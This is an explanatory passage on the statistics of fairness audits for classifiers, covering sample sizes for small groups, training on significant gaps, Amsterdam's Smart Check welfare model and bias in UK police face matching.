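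Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, α. A classifier meets their version of equalised odds if neither error rate differs between the groups by more than α. Their test flags a classifier when the larger gap in the sample exceeds α/2. They prove that, with probability above 1 − δ, the test clears a classifier with no gap and flags one with a gap of at least α, provided that the number of people in the sample is more than

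16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P).

P is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the opening example, these are the small group's positives, who make up 0.5% of the population. For a tolerance of 10 points and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 2.1 million people.

This is a worst-case guarantee. Judging by the ordinary margin of error, a sample of roughly 50,000 would probably be enough. The formula is more useful for showing how the required sample grows. Halving the tolerance quadruples it, and halving the rarest combination's share of the population doubles it. For equal opportunity, only the rarest group of *positives* matters. If the small group's base rate is 10%, its positives are the same 0.5% of the population, so the weaker rule barely reduces the required sample. If the base rate is 90% in both groups, they are 4.5%, and the required sample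 is about a ninth of what equalised odds needs.

No procedure can avoid this dependence, because someone has to observe enough of the rare cases. But since true positive rates are calculated within each group, an auditor can collect 1,700 members of the small group directly instead of sampling 34,000 people at random to find them. Woodworth and colleagues see the requirement as a reason to seek out data on minorities that a developer might otherwise ignore.

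The tolerance should apply to rates within each group rather than to shares of the whole population. The small group's positives are 0.5% of the population, so a classifier that rejected all of them would change population-wide shares by at most half a percentage point. It would pass a check with a 5-point tolerance on those shares.

### What a tolerance can and cannot settle

A tolerance must reflect how large a difference people are willing to accept and also leave room for chance. With only 50 positives in the small group, a 5-point tolerance handles chance poorly. If the true rates are 80% in both groups, the measured gap will exceed 5 points in about 39% of samples. If the small group's true rate is only 70% and the other group's is still 80%, the classifier will pass about 21% of the time.

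Widening the tolerance to 11 points would prevent most false alarms, but it would also excuse real gaps of 10 points. It makes more sense to base the tolerance on how much harm a gap would do, and to report the margin of error separately. If the margin is too wide to tell whether the gap is within the tolerance, the auditor has not established that the classifier passes.

In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) calculate this uncertainty. For each group, they count true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, then draw many sets of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced those counts. Each draw gives a possible equal opportunity gap, so the result is a distribution of possible gaps. For 40 acceptances among 50 positives, the method would put the true positive rate at roughly 67% to 89%. They also set a tolerance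 for differences too small to matter, called a "region of practical equivalence". In their comparisons on the Adult dataset, it covered differences of up to one percentage point in accuracy and in the equal opportunity gap.

The distribution of results matters most when researchers rank fairness methods on small datasets. German Credit, a common benchmark, has 1,000 people. Barrainkua and colleagues divided it into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating so that each part was tested once. They repeated this with 10,000 different divisions. The equal opportunity results varied more across divisions than accuracy did.

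In one comparison, a model trained with a fairness constraint had higher measured accuracy than a post-processed one (73% against 71%) and a smaller measured gap (5 points against 11). The estimated probability that it was really better on both was only about 0.3, and the probability that it was worse on both was 0.16. A comparison on the Adult dataset also gave a probability of 0.3, but there the reason was that the two models tied on accuracy. The one with the smaller measured gap was almost certainly fairer.

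### Combined groups in the standard benchmarks

The shortage of positives gets worse when an audit combines attributes. A model can treat women and men alike, and Black and white people alike, while treating Black women badly. The auditor has to test race and sex together to detect this, and each added attribute divides the same people into smaller groups.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) did this with the three most common benchmarks. It trained models on deliberately small samples and tested them on the rest of the data. The averages below are for the most detailed groups, such as white women under 25.

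| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive outcome | Income above $50,000 (good for the person) | Reoffending within two years (bad) | Good credit (good) |
| Attributes combined | Race, sex, age, US or foreign origin | Race, sex, age | Sex, age, foreign-worker status |
| People in the training sample | 4,522 | 993 | 500 |
| Most detailed groups possible | 80 | 12 | 12 |
| Average people in each | 57 | 83 | 42 |
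| Average positives in each | 14 | 41 | 29 |
| Groups tested, broad and detailed | 221 | 35 | 31 |
| Significant gaps found on test data | 61 | 29 | 0.3 |

With 14 positives, a true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 21 points. Many groups have far fewer than the average, and the researchers left out any with fewer than two members. (The paper prints lower averages: 4.9 positives per group for Adult, 14.2 for COMPAS and 10.9 for German Credit. It divides the sample by every group it tests, including broad ones such as all women, even though those groups overlap.)

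The last row gives averages over ten splits of the data, and each gap compares one group with everyone else. Even if no gaps existed on Adult, 221 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 11 false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps they report.

German Credit has almost no significant gaps, but its test sample has only 500 people, compared with about 40,700 for Adult. The model may treat the groups similarly, or the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

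Some auditing algorithms search for badly treated groups without testing every combination. This saves computing time but doesn't add data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that such algorithms still give yes/no results based on noisy estimates, and proposes reporting a range of uncertainty for each small group instead.

### Training on real gaps instead of noise

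Noise is a bigger problem when a developer uses the measured gaps to train the model. Most training methods penalise every gap in the training data, whether it is based on five people or five thousand. The model can then learn to remove gaps that arose by chance, which reduces accuracy and does little to narrow gaps among people outside that data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this "fairness overfitting".

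The paper's alternative starts with a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval around a group's gap. If a group's true positive rate is 15 points below everyone else's, with a margin of 11 points, the excess is 4 points. If the gap is 8 points with the same margin, the interval contains zero, so the excess is zero. The model's score is the average excess over all the groups.

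The training method, SAFER, applies a similar idea while the model learns:

1. It replaces each yes/no decision with a smooth approximation that changes quickly near the threshold, so that small adjustments to the model have a measurable effect.
2. It calculates how strongly the data contradict the assumption that a group's true positive rate equals everyone else's.
3. It penalises gaps with strong evidence behind them and almost ignores the rest, apart from a small pull towards equality in every group.

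The researchers use a likelihood-ratio test for step 2. The more familiar approach of dividing the gap by its estimated standard error can fail in tiny groups. If a model accepts all three of a group's positives, the estimated standard error is close to zero and the gap looks almost certain. When the researchers tried that approach on the Adult dataset, 2.7% of the groups accounted for 99% of the penalty.

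The clearest test of whether SAFER can tell real gaps from noise used artificial data, for which the researchers knew the true rates. They gave a large group a true positive rate of 85% and several small groups a rate of 70%, then varied the number of positive cases in the small groups.

| Approximate positives in the small group | Share of real 15-point gaps found significant |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
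| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

In a related test, groups with about six positives had an average gap of 18.5 points on the training data and 20 points on new data. An ordinary penalty cut the training gap by 9 points but the gap on new data by only 3.7. With similar predictive accuracy, SAFER cut the training gap by 9.8 points and the gap on new data by 7.1. This is good evidence that the ordinary penalty overfitted. SAFER also tended to leave smaller significant gaps in the better-measured groups, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

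On real data, the researchers set a fairness target of at least halving the average significant excess, then compared the methods' predictions by log loss. Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. SAFER had the lowest log loss on all five datasets, but its lead over the ordinary penalty was large only on Adult (0.383 against 0.411). On the other four, the lead was less than 0.01, and on COMPAS the penalty narrowly missed the fairness target.

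German Credit provides the strongest support for ignoring weak evidence. When the method did so, log loss stayed near 0.53 as the fairness penalty increased. Otherwise, log loss rose to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a 50% chance. Penalising gaps that were mostly noise had removed nearly all of the model's predictive value. But ignoring weak evidence made no difference on COMPAS, and it mattered on Adult only under strong penalties. Much of SAFER's advantage there came from the smooth approximation in step 1.

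The paper focuses on equal opportunity on the grounds that data are scarcest there. Demographic parity uses everyone in a group, whereas equal opportunity uses only the positives, who are about a quarter of the people in Adult. But this ranking leaves out equalised odds, which is limited by the number of positives or the number of negatives, whichever is smaller. In German Credit, 70% of people are positive, so false positive rates are harder to measure than true positive rates, and equal opportunity is easier to check than equalised odds.

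SAFER also has a drawback that its accuracy figures do not show. If a group has five positives, the method will usually miss a real 15-point gap and so do little to correct it. Hardt and colleagues wanted the decision maker to bear the burden of uncertainty, but here the small group bears it again. The SAFER paper acknowledges this problem and recommends treating such groups as unresolved and publishing their raw gaps, confidence intervals and counts, along with the smallest gap the audit could have detected. A developer could also collect more data, pool similar groups, or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff apply its decisions.

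### Estimating the best possible trade-off

A fair model may be inaccurate because the method is poor or because the data don't allow better accuracy. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve at each size of equal opportunity gap. Its method needs no model, only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person is positive.

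The most accurate classifier without a fairness rule accepts everyone with a probability of at least 50%. Under equal opportunity, the best thresholds are

1 / (2 − λ/π₁) for the group with the higher true positive rate, and

1 / (2 + λ/π₀) for the other group.

Each π is the share of the whole population that is both in that group and positive, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the opening example, if both groups have a base rate of 10%, the shares are 9.5% for the large group and 0.5% for the small one. If the small group has the lower true positive rate, a λ of 0.005 lowers its threshold from 50% to 33% and raises the large group's only to 51%. The algorithm tries different values of λ, narrowing the range each time, and estimates the error rate and the gap at each value.

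Soft labels make better use of a small group because all 500 members contribute to the estimated true positive rate, not only the 50 recorded positives. To get the estimate, add up the probabilities of being positive for the people accepted and divide by the sum for the whole group. But the thresholds depend on π, the share of positives, which is hard to estimate when it is small. With the other terms fixed, the paper's bound on the sample needed can grow as 1/π⁴, so halving π can multiply the bound by 16.

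Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, on Adult, and on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labelled by about 50 people. They divided the photographs by subject in two ways, using one division as the outcome and the other as the protected group. Over five runs, the method's average estimated error was lower than that of every rival method at the same equal opportunity gap, and it varied least between runs.

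How far this applies to real decisions depends on the soft labels. Standard fairness datasets have none, so the ones for Adult came from a logistic regression. If that model underestimates high earners in a small group, the estimate of what is possible for them will be wrong too, and a larger sample will not correct it.

### When a parity limit reverses the gap

Controlling demographic parity in the hope that equal opportunity follows can fail badly, as Rivas and Frank (2026) show in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. Some developers might prefer this approach because they can measure demographic parity with more people and without labels. Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on Adult to withstand small, deliberate changes to the inputs, while limiting the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. They tightened that limit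 in five steps, from about 16 percentage points to 7.

These results are averages over three runs under the strongest attack tested. A positive gap means the rate is higher for men.

| | Logistic regression, loosest limit | Logistic regression, tightest limit | Neural network, loosest limit | Neural network, tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in acceptance rates | 15.4 points | 0.3 points | 14.8 points | 2.9 points |
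| Gap in true positive rates | +9.8 points | −19.9 points | +1.8 points | −22.5 points |

The models met every limit on the validation data, and the gap in acceptance rates almost disappeared for the logistic regression. But high-earning men, who had been more likely than high-earning women to receive a positive prediction, were now much less likely than those women to receive one. The acceptance-rate identity from the first section explains how this can happen. A smaller share of women than men in Adult have high incomes, so for acceptance rates to be equal, women must have a higher true positive rate, a higher false positive rate, or both.

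Rivas and Frank also show that if men start with a lead of e points, the gap changes sign exactly when women's true positive rate improves relative to men's by more than e points. At the middle limit, on unaltered data, the logistic regression's true positive rate fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 for women. This relative change of 20.3 points exceeded men's original lead of 17.3, leaving women 3 points ahead. Most of the change came from the model missing more high-earning men.

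The average gap passes through zero somewhere between the loosest and tightest limits, but results near that point varied too much between runs for a developer to rely on it. For the logistic regression under the strongest attack, the average gap was +3.0 points at one limit and −2.7 at the next, with a standard deviation of about 5 points at both. Part of that variation is sampling error, as in the opening example. Each test set had about 9,000 people but only around 330 high-earning women, so a true positive rate near 50% for women would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

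## Public services: choosing whom to help and whom to investigate

Public bodies use predictions both to offer help and to start investigations, and the errors that harm people differ between the two. An agency with too few places on a support programme harms people mainly by missing those who need one, while a welfare office that investigates applicants does so mainly by investigating people who did nothing wrong.

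In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam advises its data scientists to measure fairness by comparing false negatives or true positive rates across groups when a model allocates help, and false positives when it triggers a penalty or an investigation. The advice follows a decision tree from Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing models.

### Too few places for everyone in need

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), two of whom worked on Aequitas, tested equal opportunity on programmes that offer help. They studied four problems in which an organisation could help only a fixed number of people, properties or projects. Three came from work with public authorities, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, an American crowdfunding site for classroom supplies. In each, the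 positive outcome is the bad event the organisation wants to prevent, and selection is meant to help.

| Programme | Positive outcome | Records | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within 12 months | 61,192 | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 4,593 | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
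| School support, El Salvador | Not returning to school the next year | 801,242 | 25% | 10,000 | Pupils much older than their classmates, and others |
| Help with crowdfunding appeals, United States | Appeal not fully funded within four months | 210,310 | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

With a fixed number of places, the two kinds of error are linked. If the agency fills every place, then

people missed = people in need − places + false positives.

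Each false positive therefore leaves one more person in need without help, but usually does little other harm. Someone who would not have returned to jail gets an unnecessary offer of mental health care, whereas someone the county misses may be locked up again. Housing inspections are a less clear case, because they protect tenants but can burden landlords.

The agency usually misses most people in need, however good its model is, because it has too few places. In El Salvador, the list had 10,000 places for a yearly cohort of about 300,000 students, of whom roughly 75,000 would not return. A perfect list would have reached 13% of those 75,000. The models were about twice as precise as random selection, so their lists reached about 7%, and only about 2% of the students who would have returned anyway got a place.

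Rodolfa and colleagues therefore compared true positive rates as ratios. If an agency reaches 10% of those in need in one group and 4% in another, the rates differ by only 6 points, but people in need in the first group are two and a half times as likely to get help. The false negative rates, 90% and 96%, look almost equal.

### Dividing the places between groups

To equalise true positive rates, Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own score threshold while keeping the total number of places fixed. Their method has four steps:

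1. Rank the members of each group by score, using a past cohort whose outcomes are known.
2. For each person, calculate the share of the group's positives that the agency would reach by going that far down the group's list.
3. Merge the lists in order of that share and take people from the top until the places run out. This determines how many places each group gets.
4. In the next cohort, give each group that number of places and fill them with its highest scorers.

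The share in step 2 can only rise as the agency moves down a list, so apart from ties, only one division of the places equalises the rates.

Suppose an agency has 100 places, and each of two groups has 200 people in need and 800 others. When the agency ranks everyone together, 70 people from group A get places, including 42 in need, and 30 from group B, including 18 in need. The true positive rates are 21% and 9%. If half the people near the cut-off in each group need help, the agency can equalise these rates by moving 24 places from A to B. It then reaches 30 people in need in each group, or 15%, and still reaches 60 in total.

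Equalised odds does not hold, because the false positive rate is now 2% in group A (16 people) and 3% in group B (24 people). The total is still 40, and these people were offered help they did not need, so few of them would have reason to complain about the difference.

The change can leave even more people in need without help if the score works badly for group B. If only 30% of the next people on group B's list need help, the agency has to move 30 places to group B. It then reaches 27 people in need in each group, 54 in all instead of 60.

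Rodolfa and colleagues also showed that two more elaborate methods amount to multiplying each group's predicted probabilities by a constant when each person's group is known. This leaves the order within each group unchanged, so for a given number of places it selects the same people as setting a separate threshold for each group would. Another method constrains false negative rates during training. When they selected the 500 highest scorers from a model trained this way, the racial disparity was no smaller than with an ordinary model, because the constraint does not guarantee equality at a cut-off set by the number of places.

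### How much precision the agencies lost

Without adjustment, every problem had a large disparity. In Johnson County, the models' true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others. In El Salvador, the disparity reached 250%. In San Jose, the early models favoured higher-income neighbourhoods.

Setting separate thresholds substantially reduced these disparities, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four problems, which is fewer than five people on a list of 500. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. This does not prove that no precision was lost, but the estimated changes were small.

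Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a short list has a high cut-off, and people in need are common just above and just below it, so an agency can move places from one group to another and still help almost as many people in need. Second, the models may have predicted about as well for one group as for another. They expect a larger trade-off where places are plentiful or where the available facts predict much less well for one group. The lender in the credit-score study was closer to those conditions, and equal opportunity had a noticeable cost for it.

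### Results on later cohorts

The researchers set the thresholds using one period and tested them on people from a later one, repeating this over 5 to 10 periods depending on the problem. In Johnson County, the unadjusted models were 40% to 100% more likely to reach white people in need than Black people in need. With the adjustment, the rates for the two groups stayed nearly equal in later cohorts.

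For Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, the results varied much more. The shortage of positive cases described in the previous section affects the choice of model as well as the audit. Rodolfa and colleagues found that choosing the best-performing model separately for each group closed the gap for Hispanic people less effectively than using one model for everyone. With so few cases, a model may look best for a group only by chance. The agency then overestimates how many of the group's places will go to people in need, and gives the group too few places. When they resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20% of the population, the separate models did about as well as the single one.

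This is good evidence that equal true positive rates can last from one year to the next, although it comes from historical records. San Jose confirmed its model's accuracy in a four-month field trial in 2017, but that doesn't show whether the thresholds kept true positive rates equal across groups in use.

The outcomes are also imperfect measures of need. A jail booking depends on what the police do as well as on a person's mental health. If police book Black residents more readily, reaching the same share of people who will be booked in each racial group may not mean reaching the same share of those who need care.

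### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department used a model called Smart Check to score new applications for benefits and flag those that seemed to need further investigation. Here the positive outcome is that an application warrants investigation, and a positive prediction is usually bad for the applicant.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one member of staff then checked whether the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

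Even with human review, a wrong flag could harm an applicant. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations into applications, according to figures from a city adviser. The figures appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

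A missed error can also hurt applicants, because they must repay any benefits they should not have received. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that preventing such debts was one of the city's aims. The city estimated that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. False negatives therefore mattered too, but the city chose to equalise a different error.

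### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam chose what it called the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate, although it is related to the latter:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

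Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The base rates and true positive rates below are calculated from those figures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
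| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among applicants who should not have been investigated, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because it also counts people whose applications did warrant investigation, and they were a larger share of the non-Dutch group than of the Dutch group.

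Equalising the city's measure would still have left a gap in false positive rates. If the non-Dutch share had fallen to 13.7%, the false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

Under the city's coding, equal opportunity would have required the 44% and 59% to be equal. The city could have met that requirement by flagging more Dutch applicants, which would have meant investigating more people needlessly. As with the COMPAS scores, equal opportunity would protect people who did nothing wrong only if the city counted a correct application as the positive outcome.

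The false positive share is more practical when the city doesn't know how many unflagged applications were correct. The city needs that number to calculate a false positive rate, but it may never find out. The City of Amsterdam recommends the share for cases where such information is missing.

However, no measure of false positives would have corrected for faulty labels. The city acknowledged that deciding which applications were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. If caseworkers were too quick to suspect one group, a model that copied their judgments would appear accurate.

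### Adjusting the training data

The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes and found the opposite pattern, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often.

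To correct the model, the city retrained it on reweighted data. Among past applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between errors and the facts common among non-Western applicants. Reweighting uses nationality only during training, whereas separate thresholds would have required it for every decision.

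On the test data, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, but the share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before. Parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened. The city later said it had not checked for differences between applicants with and without children.

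Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also expected fewer unnecessary investigations.

### What happened in live use

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023. The gaps reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

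Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and were about as likely to find a problem as under the old process. The final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, appears more favourable, with better performance than the old method and fewer false positives, but its analysis of bias was inconclusive. The city ran tests for Lighthouse and gave it totals for each group, but could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which makes any comparison with the caseworkers hard to check.

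Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data tends to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. The city could have corrected for this by raising the threshold, but the low threshold alone does not explain why the gaps changed direction.

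Chance may explain part of the change. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be about 12%, a gap of 2 points with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would produce a gap just outside the margin of error. A pilot of this size could show that the correction had not clearly worked, but it was too small to measure the remaining bias precisely.

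The two projects also tested their corrections differently. Rodolfa and colleagues set thresholds on one cohort, checked them on the next and repeated this several times. Amsterdam did not test its reweighted model on a later group of applicants until the live pilot, when a wrong flag could lead to an investigation.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project manager had wanted to test for about another year. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

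Some objections would have applied even if false positive rates had been equal. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. Its members argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the project, also recommended stopping it, partly because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of unequal treatment.

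After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers, who had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to that process was also a decision. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

### Testing on newer cases

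Amsterdam had seen a similar problem with another model, which helped staff decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. The city compared false positive rates between groups because investigations burden residents, and it considered a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 acceptable.

The result depended on how the team divided its data. The lower false positive rate was on average 60% of the higher one when the team tested the model on newer cases, but 84% when it shuffled old and new cases together before dividing them, as the team reports in *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*. The team believed, perhaps rightly, that the original test set had an unrepresentative mix of cases. But a model in use receives only new cases, so the 60% figure may have better indicated how it would perform.

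Dutch authorities are still working out how to test algorithms for discrimination. A national technical agreement on methods was in development when TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) appeared in March 2026. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the government wrote that fraud detection should avoid needless checks on citizens as far as possible, which makes false positives a central concern. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, asked ten municipalities to publish the impact assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms. It also gives an example of how outdated records can mislead an algorithm. If someone once had too many assets for benefits but no longer does, and the municipality has not updated its records, the algorithm may wrongly treat that person as ineligible.

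## Police face matching: when false positives are the main harm

British police run about 25,000 searches a month for unidentified faces in the Police National Database, which holds roughly 19 million photographs of people they have detained. An officer submits a picture, usually from CCTV, a phone or social media, and the software returns the custody photographs it scores as most similar. A trained operator and an investigating officer then compare the faces by eye. As with welfare investigations, a wrong result can place an innocent person under suspicion.

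The Home Office published an independent test of the software in December 2025, along with the *Summary* (2025) that gives these figures. At one setting in the test, the software came very close to equal opportunity, but wrong matches were far more common in searches for Black and Asian people than in searches for white people.

### How the laboratory tested the software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory, which is Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 images, almost all of them real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It reported two measures:

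- The correct-find rate is the share of searches for someone in the database that return that person's photograph. The laboratory ran 3,513 of these searches.
- The wrong-match rate is the share of searches for someone *not* in the database that return anybody at all. The laboratory ran 3,914 of these, after removing the volunteer's own photograph so that any match had to be wrong.

If the positive outcome is that the person is in the database, these two rates are the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A positive result is usually bad for the person the software picks out.

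Unlike in the earlier cases, where errors harmed the people being classified, a wrong match in a database search harms a stranger whose custody photograph resembles the submitted picture. The laboratory grouped its results by the person in the submitted picture, but most of these strangers belong to the same demographic group as that person, so the wrong-match rate is still a reasonable guide to which groups bear the harm.

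### A small gap in one error and a large gap in the other

The software returns a photograph only if its similarity score is above a threshold. The laboratory published both rates at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct finds: Asian | Correct finds: Black | Correct finds: white | Wrong matches: Asian | Wrong matches: Black | Wrong matches: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
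| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the correct-find rates differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, which approximately satisfies equal opportunity, but the wrong-match rates differ by up to 5.5 points. The software missed white people about twice as often as Asian people (1.3% against 0.6%). When the person was not in the database, a search for a Black person was about 140 times as likely to produce a wrong match as a search for a white person.

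That last ratio is imprecise because a single volunteer accounts for all the wrong matches among white volunteers, which makes the standard error of the white rate as large as the rate itself. But the difference between white volunteers and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The problem is clearer when the results are split by both ethnicity and gender. At a threshold of 0.8, the correct-find rate for Black women was 99.4%, the second highest of the six groups, so judged by equal opportunity, they are among the groups for whom the software works best. But their wrong-match rate was 9.9%, the highest of the six, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women.

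Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 widens the gap in correct finds from 0.3 to 11 points but reduces the gap in wrong matches from 39 points to zero. Someone who chose the threshold by equal opportunity alone would therefore pick 0.7, where 72% of searches for Black women who are not in the database produce a wrong match. Hardt and colleagues had loans and college places in mind when they dropped the condition on false positives. There, a false positive gives someone a benefit. In a police search, it exposes someone to suspicion, so equal opportunity leaves out the error that matters most to innocent people. It would cover that error only if being absent from the database were the positive outcome. The same recoding changed the result for reoffending scores.

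At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no wrong matches, but it failed equal opportunity because it found 98% of the Asian people in the database and 87% of the Black people. It is hard to call this unfair to Black suspects, who are less likely to be identified. Victims have a better complaint, since the police are more likely to miss some offenders than others. Of the five thresholds, 0.85 is the best compromise on these photographs, with gaps between groups of 2.4 percentage points in correct matches and 0.6 points in wrong matches.

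### Why one threshold affects the two errors so differently

Two clear photographs of the same person usually get a very high score. In the test, about 92% of correct matches scored above 0.9 and 99% scored above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.8, the system misses hardly anyone in any group, so the correct-find rates cannot differ much.

Whether a search produces a wrong match depends on how high the most similar stranger in the database scores. If that score tends to be slightly higher for one group, the share of that group's searches above a high threshold can be many times larger. Suppose the top stranger's score averages 0.62 in searches for white people and 0.70 in searches for Black people, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.06.

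| Threshold | Wrong matches, white | Wrong matches, Black | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9% | 50% | 41 points | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.13% | 4.8% | 4.6 points | 35 |
| 0.9 | 0.0002% | 0.04% | 0.04 points | about 280 |

These invented figures roughly reproduce the laboratory's results. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate for every group and narrows the gap in percentage points, but it increases the ratio between the groups' rates. In the real test, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was about 4 at a threshold of 0.7, 10 at 0.75 and 140 at 0.8. An auditor who looked only at ratios could conclude that the safer threshold was less fair.

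Separate thresholds for each group could bring the wrong-match rates closer together, as they did with true positive rates in lending. But the police would have to guess the ethnicity of someone they have not identified.

The test does not show how often real searches go wrong. The Police National Database has about 100 times as many photographs as the laboratory used, so many more strangers might score above any given threshold. The volunteers' pictures were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many CCTV stills. The laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

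### Who appears in the results

The number of wrong matches a group receives also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the top-ranked wrong matches at a threshold of 0.7, assuming that police searched for each group in proportion to arrests. The first column below is calculated from the arrest figures in its report.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top-ranked wrong matches |
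|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

If police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women would make up 37% of these wrong matches instead of 9%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but Black women's share of the wrong matches is still about nine times their share of arrests. With equal wrong-match rates, the two columns would be much more alike, because most people wrongly matched are in the same group as the person in the submitted picture.

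### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the test was published, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but seriously harmed "operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

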